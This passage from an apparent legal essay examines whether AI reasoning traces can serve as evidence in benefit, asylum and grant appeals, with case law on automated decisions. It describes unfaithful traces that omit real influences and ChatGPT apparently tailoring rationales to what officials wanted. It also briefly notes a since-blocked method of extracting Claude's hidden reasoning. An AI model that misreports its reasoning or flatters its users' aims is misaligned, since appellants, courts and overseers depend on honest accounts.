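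Flexible rules make it easy to skip that step. A tribunal that admits almost everything may accept a fluent trace as an explanation of the refusal even though the council has proved only that the model generated the trace. Roth argues in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* that even the formal rules give litigants too few ways to scrutinise information when cross-examination cannot expose its flaws. The committee's note to Rule 707 suggests that judges should warn juries not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Tribunals have no juries, but their members could benefit from the same warning.

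### The English presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. The law was once stricter for criminal trials. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been operating properly before they could rely on a document it had produced. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, thought this requirement served no useful purpose. Parliament repealed it in 1999, and the ordinary presumption then applied to criminal trials too.

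The Post Office scandal showed the danger of relying on faulty computer records. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches, had to use an accounting system called Horizon, which often reported missing money. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office and other prosecutors obtained more than 900 convictions in cases linked to the system. Seema Misra was pregnant when a judge sent her to prison in 2010, after her lawyers had repeatedly tried to obtain more information about Horizon's faults. In 2019 the High Court found that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

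The presumption was only part of the cause. The Court of Appeal mainly criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon properly or disclose what it knew about the faults. The presumption and these failures made each other worse, because defendants had to produce evidence that the system was unreliable before the prosecution had to prove anything about it, and the Post Office had most of that evidence.

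From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption. The call concerned only criminal proceedings and did not itself change the law. A reform limited to criminal trials would not affect benefit appeals or judicial review. The ministry also suggested distinguishing software-generated evidence from material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. A trace would be hard to classify this way, because a language model generates the text and an ordinary logging program records it.

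In Ms Doyle's case, the presumption could reasonably apply to the logging program. If the log shows that the model generated a particular text at 10.14 on 3 March, a court can accept this unless she has some reason to doubt it. But presuming that the computer was in working order does not help decide whether the trace is faithful, because a language model that omits an influence from its trace may be running exactly as its developer built it. A Horizon terminal that reported a false shortfall, by contrast, was malfunctioning.

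She could still face the same problem as the subpostmasters in the Horizon cases. If a tribunal presumed the model's reasoning was sound until she proved otherwise, she would need test results, logs and earlier prompts that only the council has. She is better placed than the subpostmasters in one respect, because she can check the pension figures against her own papers.

### Should only the appellant be able to rely on a trace?

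One response to this imbalance is to let the two sides use a trace differently. Ms Doyle could rely on a remark about her moves as evidence that the council considered something irrelevant. The council could not rely on a trace without such remarks to prove that it considered only her income. The argument runs as follows:

1. A party can use its opponent's statements as evidence against the opponent, but generally cannot use its own earlier statements in the same way.
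2. The council chose the model, wrote the prompt and acted on the recommendation, so the trace is comparable to the council's own statement.
3. A model rarely treats a fact as a reason for refusal unless that fact affected its answer, but it often leaves out facts that did.
4. A remark about an unlawful factor is therefore strong evidence against the council, while the absence of one is weak evidence in its favour.
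5. Courts should let the appellant rely on the remark and should not let the council rely on the silence.

A model's trace is only partly comparable to an opposing party's statement. American law admits such statements without requiring a guarantee that they are trustworthy, on the theory that a party can hardly object to answering for its own words. If the official never opened the trace, the council can argue that the words were not its own, but it must then admit that she approved the refusal without looking at the reasoning behind it.

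The appellant may not need the comparison. She can offer the trace as a record of what the model generated and ask the court to infer that her moves played a part in the decision, much as she might point to a note in the margin of a paper file. Her argument then depends entirely on the third step, which is a matter of probability.

In the earlier invented example, frequent moves influenced the model in 20 of 100 refusals. Some of the other 80 traces might also contain an adverse remark about moves. The table shows how three patterns of remarks would change the probability that moves influenced a particular refusal.

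| Traces with an adverse remark about moves | Probability if the trace has the remark | Probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of the 20 influenced, 2 of the other 80 | 71% | 16% |
| 5 of the 20 influenced, 20 of the other 80 | 20% | 20% |
| 18 of the 20 influenced, 2 of the other 80 | 90% | 2.5% |

The top row supports giving the remark more weight than its absence. The remark raises the probability that the moves mattered from 20 to 71 per cent (5 ÷ 7), while silence lowers it only to 16 per cent (15 ÷ 93). In the middle row, the model makes the remark equally often whether or not the moves mattered, so the remark is not evidence either way.

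The middle row shows the main objection to the argument, which is that an unfaithful trace can lead to a false accusation against a council. A model might consider the possibility of carelessness, find no evidence of it and decide on income alone. It might also write a disparaging sentence that has no effect on the answer. Hint tests do not show how often this happens, because they look for omissions from the trace.

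If a claimant's application contained an instruction to discuss her nationality, or repeatedly accused the council of prejudice, the model might well discuss her nationality in the trace. A court should read the prompt alongside any remark that seems to reveal an unlawful factor, because the remark is much better evidence if nothing in the application led to it than if it repeats the claimant's own words.

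The bottom row of the table is a problem for the other half of the argument, because a clean trace from such a model is good evidence for the council, and excluding it would be unfair. The council should be able to rely on the trace as long as it also produces test results for the model. Without those results, the court cannot tell which row applies.

The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. If a court wrongly concludes in judicial review that the moves mattered, the council usually has to decide the claim again and can still refuse it on proper grounds. If the court wrongly accepts a clean trace, Ms Doyle may lose money she needs for her rent. This is a reason to act on a remark even when the evidence is not conclusive. The reason is weaker in a discrimination claim, where a mistaken finding could lead to damages and lasting harm to an official's reputation.

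In English discrimination law, section 136 of the Equality Act 2010 already provides a rule that fits this kind of evidence. A claimant first proves facts from which a court could infer discrimination if nobody offered another explanation. The claim then succeeds unless the other side shows that it did not discriminate. A remark in a trace that treated an applicant's nationality as a reason for doubt could be one of those facts, and the public body would have to answer it with stronger evidence than the rest of the trace. Section 136 would not help Ms Doyle directly, because moving frequently is not a protected characteristic. However, a court reviewing her refusal could reasonably expect the council to explain the remark about her moves.

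This is fairer than a strict one-way rule, because it lets a wrongly accused council clear itself. A strict rule would also give councils a good reason to stop storing traces, since the traces could only count against them.

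## How an appellant can obtain the trace

The rules of evidence matter only if the appellant can put the trace before a court. She has to find out whether the model produced one, whether anyone kept it and who holds it. She then has to find a law that requires the holder to release it. Ms Doyle's council stored her trace, but a council that rents a model may have no readable trace to release.

### What suppliers return and how long they keep it

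The table compares the main arrangements, using OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, Anthropic's *API and data retention* and the two companies' other documentation.

| Where the model runs | Reasoning the public body can read | What the supplier keeps by default |
|---|---|---|
| The body's own computers, with an open-weight model | The raw trace | Nothing |
| OpenAI's service | A summary, on request | Monitoring logs for up to 30 days; on one common interface, responses for at least 30 days |
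| Anthropic's service, six models including Claude Fable 5.2 | A summary, on request | Prompts and outputs for 30 days |
| Anthropic's service, other models | A summary, by default on some older models and on request on newer ones | No conversation content |

The supplier's copy of the trace will rarely help an appellant. Benefit claimants usually have a month to appeal, so a log kept for 30 days may be deleted before the supplier hears of the case. OpenAI says its monitoring logs contain prompts and responses, which may not include the raw reasoning.

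Settings that protect claimants' privacy can shorten the record further. An OpenAI customer that wants its data stored in the UK must first obtain approval for restricted logging. The strictest option, zero data retention, also stops the service from storing responses, so the council has only what its own software saved. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic now disagree about retaining data to detect misuse, but their dispute doesn't concern appeals.

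A council can keep the encrypted copy of the reasoning indefinitely, but it may lose the ability to have a model read it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on four recent models, only the account that created the encrypted text, or a linked account, can do this. If a contractor held the account, the council could lose access when the contract ended. Some users had found that they could make Claude print its hidden reasoning by editing the earlier conversation. Anthropic has blocked this method on its newest models, mainly to stop competitors from copying them, so an appellant's expert could not use it on those models. The model may also refuse a direct request for its reasoning.

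AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but Claude 4 models return a summary. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, interprets Anthropic's documentation to mean that only customers with an enterprise agreement can get the full text, so a public body should ask about access before it signs a contract. A court could in principle order Anthropic to decrypt the text, but the legal costs might exceed the value of the benefit.

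A body that has no readable text of the model's reasoning may still be able to show how much reasoning the model did. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens for each response. If the count for a refusal was zero, no trace existed, and the appellant can stop looking for one.

Running an open-weight model does not guarantee a record either. OpenAI advises developers who use gpt-oss to drop the trace from the conversation once the model has given its final answer, so software that saves only the running conversation could lose the trace. Ms Doyle's trace survived because somebody had set up a separate log.

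### The Home Office's asylum tools

An asylum claimant may know little about the text that the Home Office's two AI tools produce in her case. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses her interview transcript into a short document for the caseworker. Asylum Policy Search answers caseworkers' questions about conditions and policy in particular countries. All asylum decision-makers have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summariser since April 2026. Open Rights Group says both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the department accesses through Microsoft's Azure service.

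A summary of an interview condenses what the claimant said. It is not a reasoning trace, because it does not record how the model chose what to include or why the caseworker disbelieved her. GPT-4o predates OpenAI's reasoning models and writes no separate reasoning before it answers. The Home Office could have prompted it to work step by step in its visible output, but has refused to release the prompts. A claimant should therefore ask for the summary itself and for any exchanges with the search tool. She can test a summary more easily than a trace, because she can compare it with the transcript of her interview.

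Such a comparison would be worthwhile. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026 and failed 22 per cent. At a second stage they examined 56 and failed 30, about 15 per cent of the 203. In the pilot, 9 per cent of summaries had been inaccurate or incomplete. If the 203 were a random sample, the share of all summaries that would fail at the second stage is probably between 10 and 20 per cent, so the increase since the pilot may be small.

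The two rates may not measure the same thing. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that a summary now fails if the checker finds it useless as an overview of the case or scores it low for consistency. A separate score covers whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score there does not make it fail, so the new figures may understate omissions. The department has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so the finding that specialists checked 0.3 per cent of them is an estimate based on 203 checks and some 70,000 cases.

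The Home Office says that caseworkers decide asylum claims. Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that decision-makers cannot use the summariser to decide a claim and must read all the evidence (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). He said this six months before Open Rights Group published its findings, so he was not responding to them. Alsherif and Deen object in *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) that caseworkers read the tools' text before deciding, and that nobody requires them to check it against the source.

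In the pilot, caseworkers who had a summary spent an average of 23 minutes (32 per cent) less reviewing transcripts. Illingworth infers that the summary was replacing the transcript to that extent. That is a reasonable suspicion, but people also read faster when they already know the outline of a story. The pilot summaries gave no references, so a caseworker who wanted to check a doubtful passage had to search the whole transcript for it.

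Claimants may correct the record of their interview but do not see the summary. In an August 2026 letter, Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed that claimants "are not specifically told" that AI played a part. A claimant who does not know that AI was used has no reason to ask for the summary. Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* describes a legal opinion by three barristers that could support challenges by affected claimants. One concern in the opinion is that people cannot correct inaccurate summaries of their own data. The campaign group commissioned the opinion, which does not bind a court.

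An appellant may also have little time to obtain the trace. According to an answer on Microsoft Q&A (2025), Azure kept prompts and outputs for at most 30 days, and did not keep them at all for customers with an exemption. If the Home Office did not save a summary in the claimant's file, there might be no copy by the time of her appeal.

### Appeal papers and the duty of candour

The simplest way for Ms Doyle to get the trace is through her appeal. The First-tier Tribunal's rules for benefit cases require the council to send copies of all relevant documents in its possession with its response. A trace in which the model calculates her income is plainly relevant. If the council leaves it out, she can ask the tribunal to order the council to produce it, without first proving that the trace is faithful.

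The rules for asylum appeals are narrower. They require the Home Office to provide the interview record and any unpublished document that the refusal mentions or the department relies on. If the refusal letter does not mention the AI summary, the department can say that it did not rely on the summary either and so need not provide it. The claimant's lawyer would then have to know that a summary might exist and ask for it specifically.

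In judicial review, English courts do not normally order the parties to exchange documents. They rely on the duty of candour, which requires a public body to disclose the relevant facts even when they hurt its case. In *Huddleston* (1986), a dispute over a student grant, the Court of Appeal said that judicial review should be conducted with "all the cards face upwards on the table".

In *Tweed v Parades Commission for Northern Ireland* (2006), the House of Lords considered whether a public authority could summarise documents instead of producing them. The commission had restricted a march, and when a member of the marching lodge challenged the restriction, the commission summarised the police and other reports it had received. Lord Bingham said that an authority should ordinarily produce a document that was significant to its decision, because "any summary, however conscientiously and skilfully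 made, may distort". The Lords ordered the commission to give the reports to the judge, who would decide what the challenger should see. On this approach, a council that holds the raw trace should not offer a summary in its place.

If the official approved whatever the model recommended, an account of her decision that left out the model would be misleading. The council might argue that the trace was not significant to her decision because she never opened it, but it would at least have to disclose that it had used the model and how. The court could then order it to produce the trace.

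The duty of candour also relies on the public body to search its own files honestly. In a 2022 case about people who had crossed the Channel in small boats, the Home Office denied having a blanket policy of seizing their phones. It later admitted the policy existed, and the High Court found that it had breached the duty. A department could also mislead a court unintentionally if it does not know what its supplier's software stores.

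### Access under data-protection law

Data-protection law offers both a copy of one's personal data and an explanation of an automated decision, and people often confuse the two. Neither requires an appeal or a lawyer.

The nearest human equivalent of a trace is the internal "minute" in which a Dutch immigration officer sets out the reasoning for a draft decision. In *YS v Minister voor Immigratie* (2014), applicants for residence permits asked for their minutes. The Court of Justice held that they could have the data about themselves but not the legal analysis, because data-protection law does not create a general right to official documents. The immigration service had released minutes on request but stopped in 2009, partly because applicants misunderstood the analysis and partly because officials had begun to record less of their discussion. Public bodies might do the same with traces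 if appellants often asked for them.

The Court took a broader view in *Nowak* (2017), where it treated an examiner's comments on a candidate's script as the candidate's personal data. English courts still start from both rulings. Ms Doyle has a good claim to a remark in her trace that she may have filled in her form carelessly, because it resembles an examiner's comment. Her pension figures are also her personal data. The council could try to remove any passage that only interprets the housing benefit rules, but sending her the whole trace would be less work. An asylum claimant could use the same right to ask for her AI summary. The Home Office may withhold data if releasing it would be likely to prejudice immigration control, but it has to justify this in each case.

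In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency gave her some information about its method, but it suggested that her credit was good. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitled her to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not suffice. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

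This standard does not automatically entitle an appellant to the trace. A six-thousand-word trace could fail it for the same reason as a detailed account of every step. But the words "actually applied" help her, because a fluent explanation that omits a real influence on the decision would not meet the standard. An account of how different data would have changed the result may be more useful to her than the trace. If Ms Doyle learned that two addresses instead of four would have led to an award, she would have much of what she needed.

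Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. After this ruling, the credit agency in SCHUFA could not decide on its own to keep its factors and weights secret. A supplier might make a similar claim about hidden reasoning, and a judge could then inspect the text privately, provided someone still has it in readable form.

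English courts may take the 2025 ruling into account, but Ms Doyle would rely first on the UK's own right to information in Article 22C. Both rights generally cover only decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

### Explanations and logs under the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act avoids that limit. It applies when a body bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if an official makes the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include assessing eligibility for public benefits and examining asylum, visa and residence applications. The body must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The applicant gets an explanation written after the decision, but no right to the trace. Article 86 also applies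 only where other EU law does not already provide this right to an explanation.

The Act's logging duties are of limited use to an applicant. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically, and its supplier and user must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs are meant to help detect risks and monitor the system. The Act does not require them to include a model's reasoning, and a log of times, versions and errors might comply. These provisions give an applicant no right to see the logs, and her appeal could easily outlast the six-month minimum.

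These rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone the main duties for these high-risk uses, including logging, until 2 December 2027. It is less clear whether Article 86 is delayed too. It is outside the chapter whose main provisions they agreed to postpone, but it depends on that chapter's rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A refused applicant could argue that the Article 86 right already applies, but she should also make a GDPR request.

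### Freedom of information

Freedom of information law is useful for requesting information about the system, such as prompts, test results and whether a body uses AI at all, but not for getting one's own trace. The UK's Freedom of Information Act exempts the requester's own personal data, which she must seek through data-protection law.

Tom Elsbury, who runs a business that advises on research and development tax relief, had to challenge HMRC, the British tax authority, to get an answer to that last question. In December 2023 he asked HMRC about its use of language models. According to Linklaters, HMRC first said that it held the information but that releasing it would harm tax collection. After he complained to the Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act, HMRC changed its position and refused even to confirm that it held any information. The Commissioner accepted that refusal in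 November 2024.

Elsbury appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, citing American spellings and dashes in HMRC's letters as signs of AI. Those signs prove very little, but the tribunal did not need them. It found legal errors in the Commissioner's decision and held that the public interest favoured transparency about AI in these tax decisions. The ruling helps appellants establish that a model was involved, which they need to know first. But it does not bind other tribunals, and Elsbury had not asked for the reasoning in any particular taxpayer's case.

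Later requests have had mixed results. *Decision making machines* (Lewin and Clapp, 2026) cites *Hurfurt*, a 2026 tribunal case about the Department for Work and Pensions, as support for a strong public interest in disclosure. But in June 2026 the Information Commissioner let the Home Office withhold information about how it had evaluated its asylum pilots, accepting exemptions for developing government policy and for information given in confidence (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). According to Illingworth, five of Open Rights Group's ten requests about the tools were refused because of cost. An appellant with a one-month time limit should not wait for the outcome of such a request.

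### Completing the American record

In an American court, a claimant can ask the judge to order the agency to complete the administrative record. Courts presume that the record as filed is complete, so she needs specific evidence that the trace exists and that the agency considered it, directly or indirectly. A screenshot of the official's software showing the trace beside the recommendation would be strong evidence, unlike a general statement that the agency uses AI. If the agency never considered the trace, she would be asking the court to add outside material, which courts allow only in narrow circumstances.

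The agency may also argue that the trace is deliberative, meaning part of the discussion before the decision. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that such documents do not normally belong in the record. A claimant could reply that this rule protects frank advice between officials, and that fear of embarrassment will not make a model less frank. The reply has force, although litigation can also lead to less frank traces. The agency's argument is weakest if it has adopted the trace as its own reasoning, because it would then be withholding the reasons for its decision.

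The Privacy Act also lets US citizens and permanent residents see many of the records that federal agencies file under their names, without suing first. Foreign visa applicants cannot use it. The Act's right of access does not cover records held by state agencies, so someone challenging an unemployment ruling in Nevada would have to rely on state law and the rules of the appeal.

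## What people have won on in automated-decision cases

People won court cases against automated decisions before public bodies had any reasoning traces to store. The best-known cases involved formulas, fixed rules or statistical scores, not language models. They still show which faults persuade judges, and so whether a trace like Ms Doyle's would help to prove those faults. Courts have since begun to review decisions that officials wrote with generative AI, but no reported ruling is known to have depended on a reasoning trace.

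### Results that nobody could check

The school district in Houston, Texas, scored teachers by comparing their pupils' test results with a statistical prediction, and treated low scores as a ground for dismissal. A software company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its method secret. Teachers received their scores and a general description of the method, but their union's expert could not reproduce the scores from what the district released. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the union's due process claim go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. The district also could not promptly correct a wrong score, because recalculating it might change every other teacher's score.

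The judge rejected the union's separate argument that the scores were too irrational to use, and did not make SAS reveal its method. If the method had to stay secret, the remedy was for the district to stop basing dismissals on the scores, which it agreed to do in a settlement later that year. A trace would have added little, because a paragraph explaining that a teacher's pupils had fallen short of the prediction in maths is no easier to check than the score. Checking either requires the pupils' data and the formula.

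Idaho used a formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes. When some budgets fell sharply, the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The claimants obtained it through the courts and found that the state had discarded most of its original records as incomplete or unbelievable and built the formula from the small set that remained. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge held that the formula was so unreliable that using it denied people due process. Idaho may well have applied the formula correctly to every claimant, in which case a record of each calculation would have shown no error, because the fault was in the data used to build the formula.

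A court may uphold a decision even if part of its basis is secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a risk score produced by a secret method when sentencing a man, partly because the defendant could check the answers that went into the score and the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

In 2017 the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, went further than the American judges. Environmental groups had challenged permits for farms near protected nature reserves. Officials had relied on AERIUS, a program that calculates how much nitrogen a farm will deposit on the land around it. The court held that the government must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program fully, in good time and without waiting for a request. Otherwise, opponents could not check the basis of a decision and would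 be at a disadvantage in court. In 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to an automated valuation of a home for tax. This duty to publish is broader than the right in *Dun and Bradstreet*, where the applicant had to ask.

The 2017 AERIUS ruling left open whether the permits were lawful. The Council of State decided that in 2019, when it found that the nitrogen programme behind them breached EU nature law. But the 2017 standard is the one a trace would help most to meet. For a language model, the choices and assumptions would include the prompt, the model version and the council's test results, none of which is in the trace. They would also include choices the model made in the individual case. If the model took the higher reading of an ambiguous pension figure, the trace might be the only record of that assumption.

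### Missing notice

Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. In 2016 the state replaced their judgment with software that sorted people into tiers, each with a fixed number of hours. The change cut care for Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new method because the state's public notice of the rule change, which did not mention the software's method, was probably inadequate. A lower court struck the rule down the following year.

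The claimants won without showing that anyone's hours were wrong, although some were. The litigation revealed that the program handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people. A log of the program's steps might have exposed the error much earlier. Such a log is also better evidence than a model's trace, because a fixed program does nothing except follow its steps.

Michigan's unemployment agency went wrong at an earlier stage, because many people did not know it was investigating them. Between 2013 and 2015, its system compared claimants' reports with employers' records, sometimes after spreading a quarter's wages evenly across its weeks, and treated mismatches as signs of fraud. It then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If nobody replied in time, the system found fraud. The agency could then demand several times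 the disputed sum and seize wages and tax refunds. A later state review of about 22,000 fully automated findings found that 93 per cent were wrong.

A federal appeals court allowed a due process claim over these failures to proceed in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). The Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that claimants could seek damages from the state, which later agreed to pay $20 million. Claimants could easily have used payslips to rebut a trace showing how the system had spread their wages, but a trace would not have helped those who did not know they had been accused.

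### Calculations from the wrong figures

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used much the same arithmetic. The welfare agency took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it equally among 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income while she claimed benefits in the second half. The calculation would assign her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000. She would then have to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

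In 2019 the Australian government conceded *Amato v Commonwealth*, and the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not establish the debt the government had claimed from Deanna Amato. In 2021 the same court approved a settlement for several hundred thousand people. Nobody needed to examine the software, because the government had no legal basis for treating an average as proof of what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

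A clear record of the calculation would not have been enough to stop the scheme either. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several individual appeals that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The agency did not appeal, the tribunal did not publish decisions of that type, and the scheme continued for two more years.

*Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020), which Sales lists among the first British judicial reviews of automated government, concerned a fault in timing. Four working mothers received their wages near the end of each month. When payday fell on a weekend, their employers paid them early, so the system counted two months' wages in one assessment period and none in the next. Their benefit payments fluctuated, and they lost money overall. The English Court of Appeal held that the minister had acted irrationally by not making an exception for them.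 Everyone understood the calculation, so a trace of the system's reasoning would have added nothing to the evidence in the women's payslips and award notices.

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 a month to adults with almost no income, relied on poor data and had an appeal process that could not correct it. *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) describes how the social security agency checked applicants against their bank accounts and government databases. If the two conflicted, the rules introduced in April 2022 treated the bank check as definitive. Any deposit could count as income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) gives the examples of a temporary loan and money the applicant had received for someone else.

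Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. The new rules also lowered the income limit, so the automated checks cannot account for the whole fall. The campaigners who brought the case cited a university study that attributed many refusals to outdated employment data and suggested that the system was wrongly refusing 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people.

A refused applicant could appeal but could not submit new evidence. A trace that identified the deposit behind her refusal would have shown her what to disprove, but she could not have submitted new evidence to do so. The government conceded in court that the appeal process was too narrow. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled for the campaigners and declared several of the rules invalid, including those that authorised the automated checks. Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares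 SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025) reports that the court also required the government to let people bring new evidence on appeal.

The High Court's ruling may not be final. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the state's appeal on 25 August 2026 (Roberts, 2026) and reserved judgment, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The government told the court that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. The judges questioned whether online applications unfairly exclude people without phones or internet access. The court also admitted a research group, the Global Center on AI Governance, as a friend of the court. Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* sets out the group's argument that such systems can be harmful and discriminatory without safeguards. The judgment could therefore give wider guidance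 on automation.

### Decisions written with generative AI

Officials now also use language models to draft decisions. In the Bombay High Court's *KMG Wires (P.) Ltd. v. National Faceless Assessment Centre* (2025), an Indian tax officer had assessed a company's income at 279.1 million rupees instead of the 30.9 million it had declared. The officer disallowed some purchases, saying the supplier had not answered an official inquiry. According to the case's headnote, the supplier had in fact sent a detailed reply with supporting documents. The officer also relied on court judgments that did not exist. ThePrint reports that the court warned officials who decide disputes not to trust AI-generated information blindly and said they must check it.

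The court quashed the assessment and sent the case back. LiveLaw's *'Don't Blindly Trust AI'; Bombay High Court Quashes Income Tax Assessment* adds that the officer must give the company at least seven days' notice of any judgments relied on in the new assessment. To win, the company needed only the supplier's reply and a search for the cited cases. A trace might have shown whether the supplier's reply was in the model's prompt, which would help the tax authority find out what went wrong, but the assessment was invalid either way.

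A model's written reasons became important evidence against the government in an American case about research grants. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) ruled on the April 2025 cancellation of more than 1,400 grants. An employee of DOGE, the cost-cutting unit, had pasted short project descriptions into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He asked for a yes or no and an explanation, in a total of fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague read the grant applications. The answers went into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale". For example, ChatGPT flagged a grant to a museum of metalwork because the museum promoted "understanding and inclusivity in the field".

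The grantees could not have learned any of this from their letters, which referred to the agency's priorities and the President's agenda. The government's first administrative record contained 27 documents and nothing about ChatGPT. McMahon found it incomplete, ordered the government to supplement it and allowed the grantees to gather evidence. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, and the DOGE employees testified under oath.

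McMahon held that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal power to make them. The government blamed ChatGPT for any discrimination in the classifications. McMahon replied that "one cannot treat ChatGPT and the Government as distinct actors", because officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers wholesale. The government could not identify a single case where the employee had rejected ChatGPT's rationale and kept the grant.

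This supports letting a claimant use a model's text against the body that acted on it. But McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what the employees wanted and supplied rationales to match, so she did not treat the text as a faithful account of how it had reached its answers. The text was relevant because officials had acted on it, and the prompt showed what they were looking for. Even the incoherent rationales helped to prove that DOGE had singled out grants because of ideas it disliked.

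The rationales were also short visible answers, not a reasoning trace. A trace might have shown how ChatGPT interpreted "DEI", but the grantees did not need it once they had the prompt and the employees' testimony. The ruling may not be final. The Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* reported that it was not immediately clear whether the government planned to appeal.

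In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, an appeal court in the Argentine province of Chubut, annulled a robbery conviction because nobody could reconstruct how AI had helped to write the judgment. The judge had sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison, and the judgment included a line, evidently left over from a chatbot, offering a revised section "ready to copy and paste". The appeal court quoted this line. It accepted that the judgment might appear properly reasoned, but it could not verify how the judge had arrived at the reasons.

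The province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed that ruling in March 2026 in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that an appeal court reviews the reasons in the judgment, and that a judge's deliberation is secret. Judges must follow the province's rules on AI, which require effective human control, but a breach invalidates a judgment only if it causes concrete harm or substantially affects a constitutional guarantee. The court sent the case back for a different panel to hear the defendant's original objections to the evidence.

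On this approach, a defendant could not demand the chatbot's trace, and the lack of one would not help his case. The court relied partly on judicial independence, which a benefits officer does not have, so its reasoning should not extend automatically to administrative decisions. But American officials already have similar protection under *Morgan*.

### What the winners had to prove

Most of the winners only had to prove a fault in the rules, the data or the procedure, which can be much easier than proving what caused the result in one person's case. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), Ed Bridges challenged the police's use of automated facial recognition in public places. The Court of Appeal ruled for him partly because the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. He did not have to prove that it was biased,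 or that it had misidentified him.

Ms Doyle's adviser could look for similar faults in the council's test results and prompt, though a strange remark in the trace might be the reason to ask for them.

*Loomis* and the Chubut case do not fit the idea that people win when they cannot check a decision. In both, the court could instead review the judge's own stated reasons. The Houston teachers had no such reasons to examine, because the score itself was the ground for dismissal. The humanities grants case is a different kind of exception, because the claimants did use a model's recorded words, but as evidence against the officials who had adopted them.

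These cases don't show that traces are unnecessary. Reported cases are unrepresentative because they tend to be brought by unions, campaigners or large groups of claimants with lawyers. These claimants look for faults that affect everyone. Individual benefit appeals often end, as Carney's did, in tribunals that don't publish their decisions, so a trace could already have helped someone win without any lawyer hearing of it.

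The other reason is that a formula makes the same mistake in every similar case. By showing that averaging was wrong for Deanna Amato, the claimants showed that it was wrong for everyone in her position. A language model might interpret the same ambiguous figure against one claimant and in favour of another, and nobody could detect this from a published rule. A trace of the model's reasoning would be more useful here than in any of the formula cases, unless it left out whatever led to the interpretation.

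A trace could even make it harder for Ms Doyle to win on the ground that succeeded in Houston. She could argue that she has no meaningful way to check the refusal because nobody can recalculate a language model's output by hand. The council could answer that the trace shows the whole calculation and invite her to check it. That would be a good answer if she disputed the arithmetic, but not if she suspected that her addresses had influenced the result.

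## Checking a trace by re-running the decision

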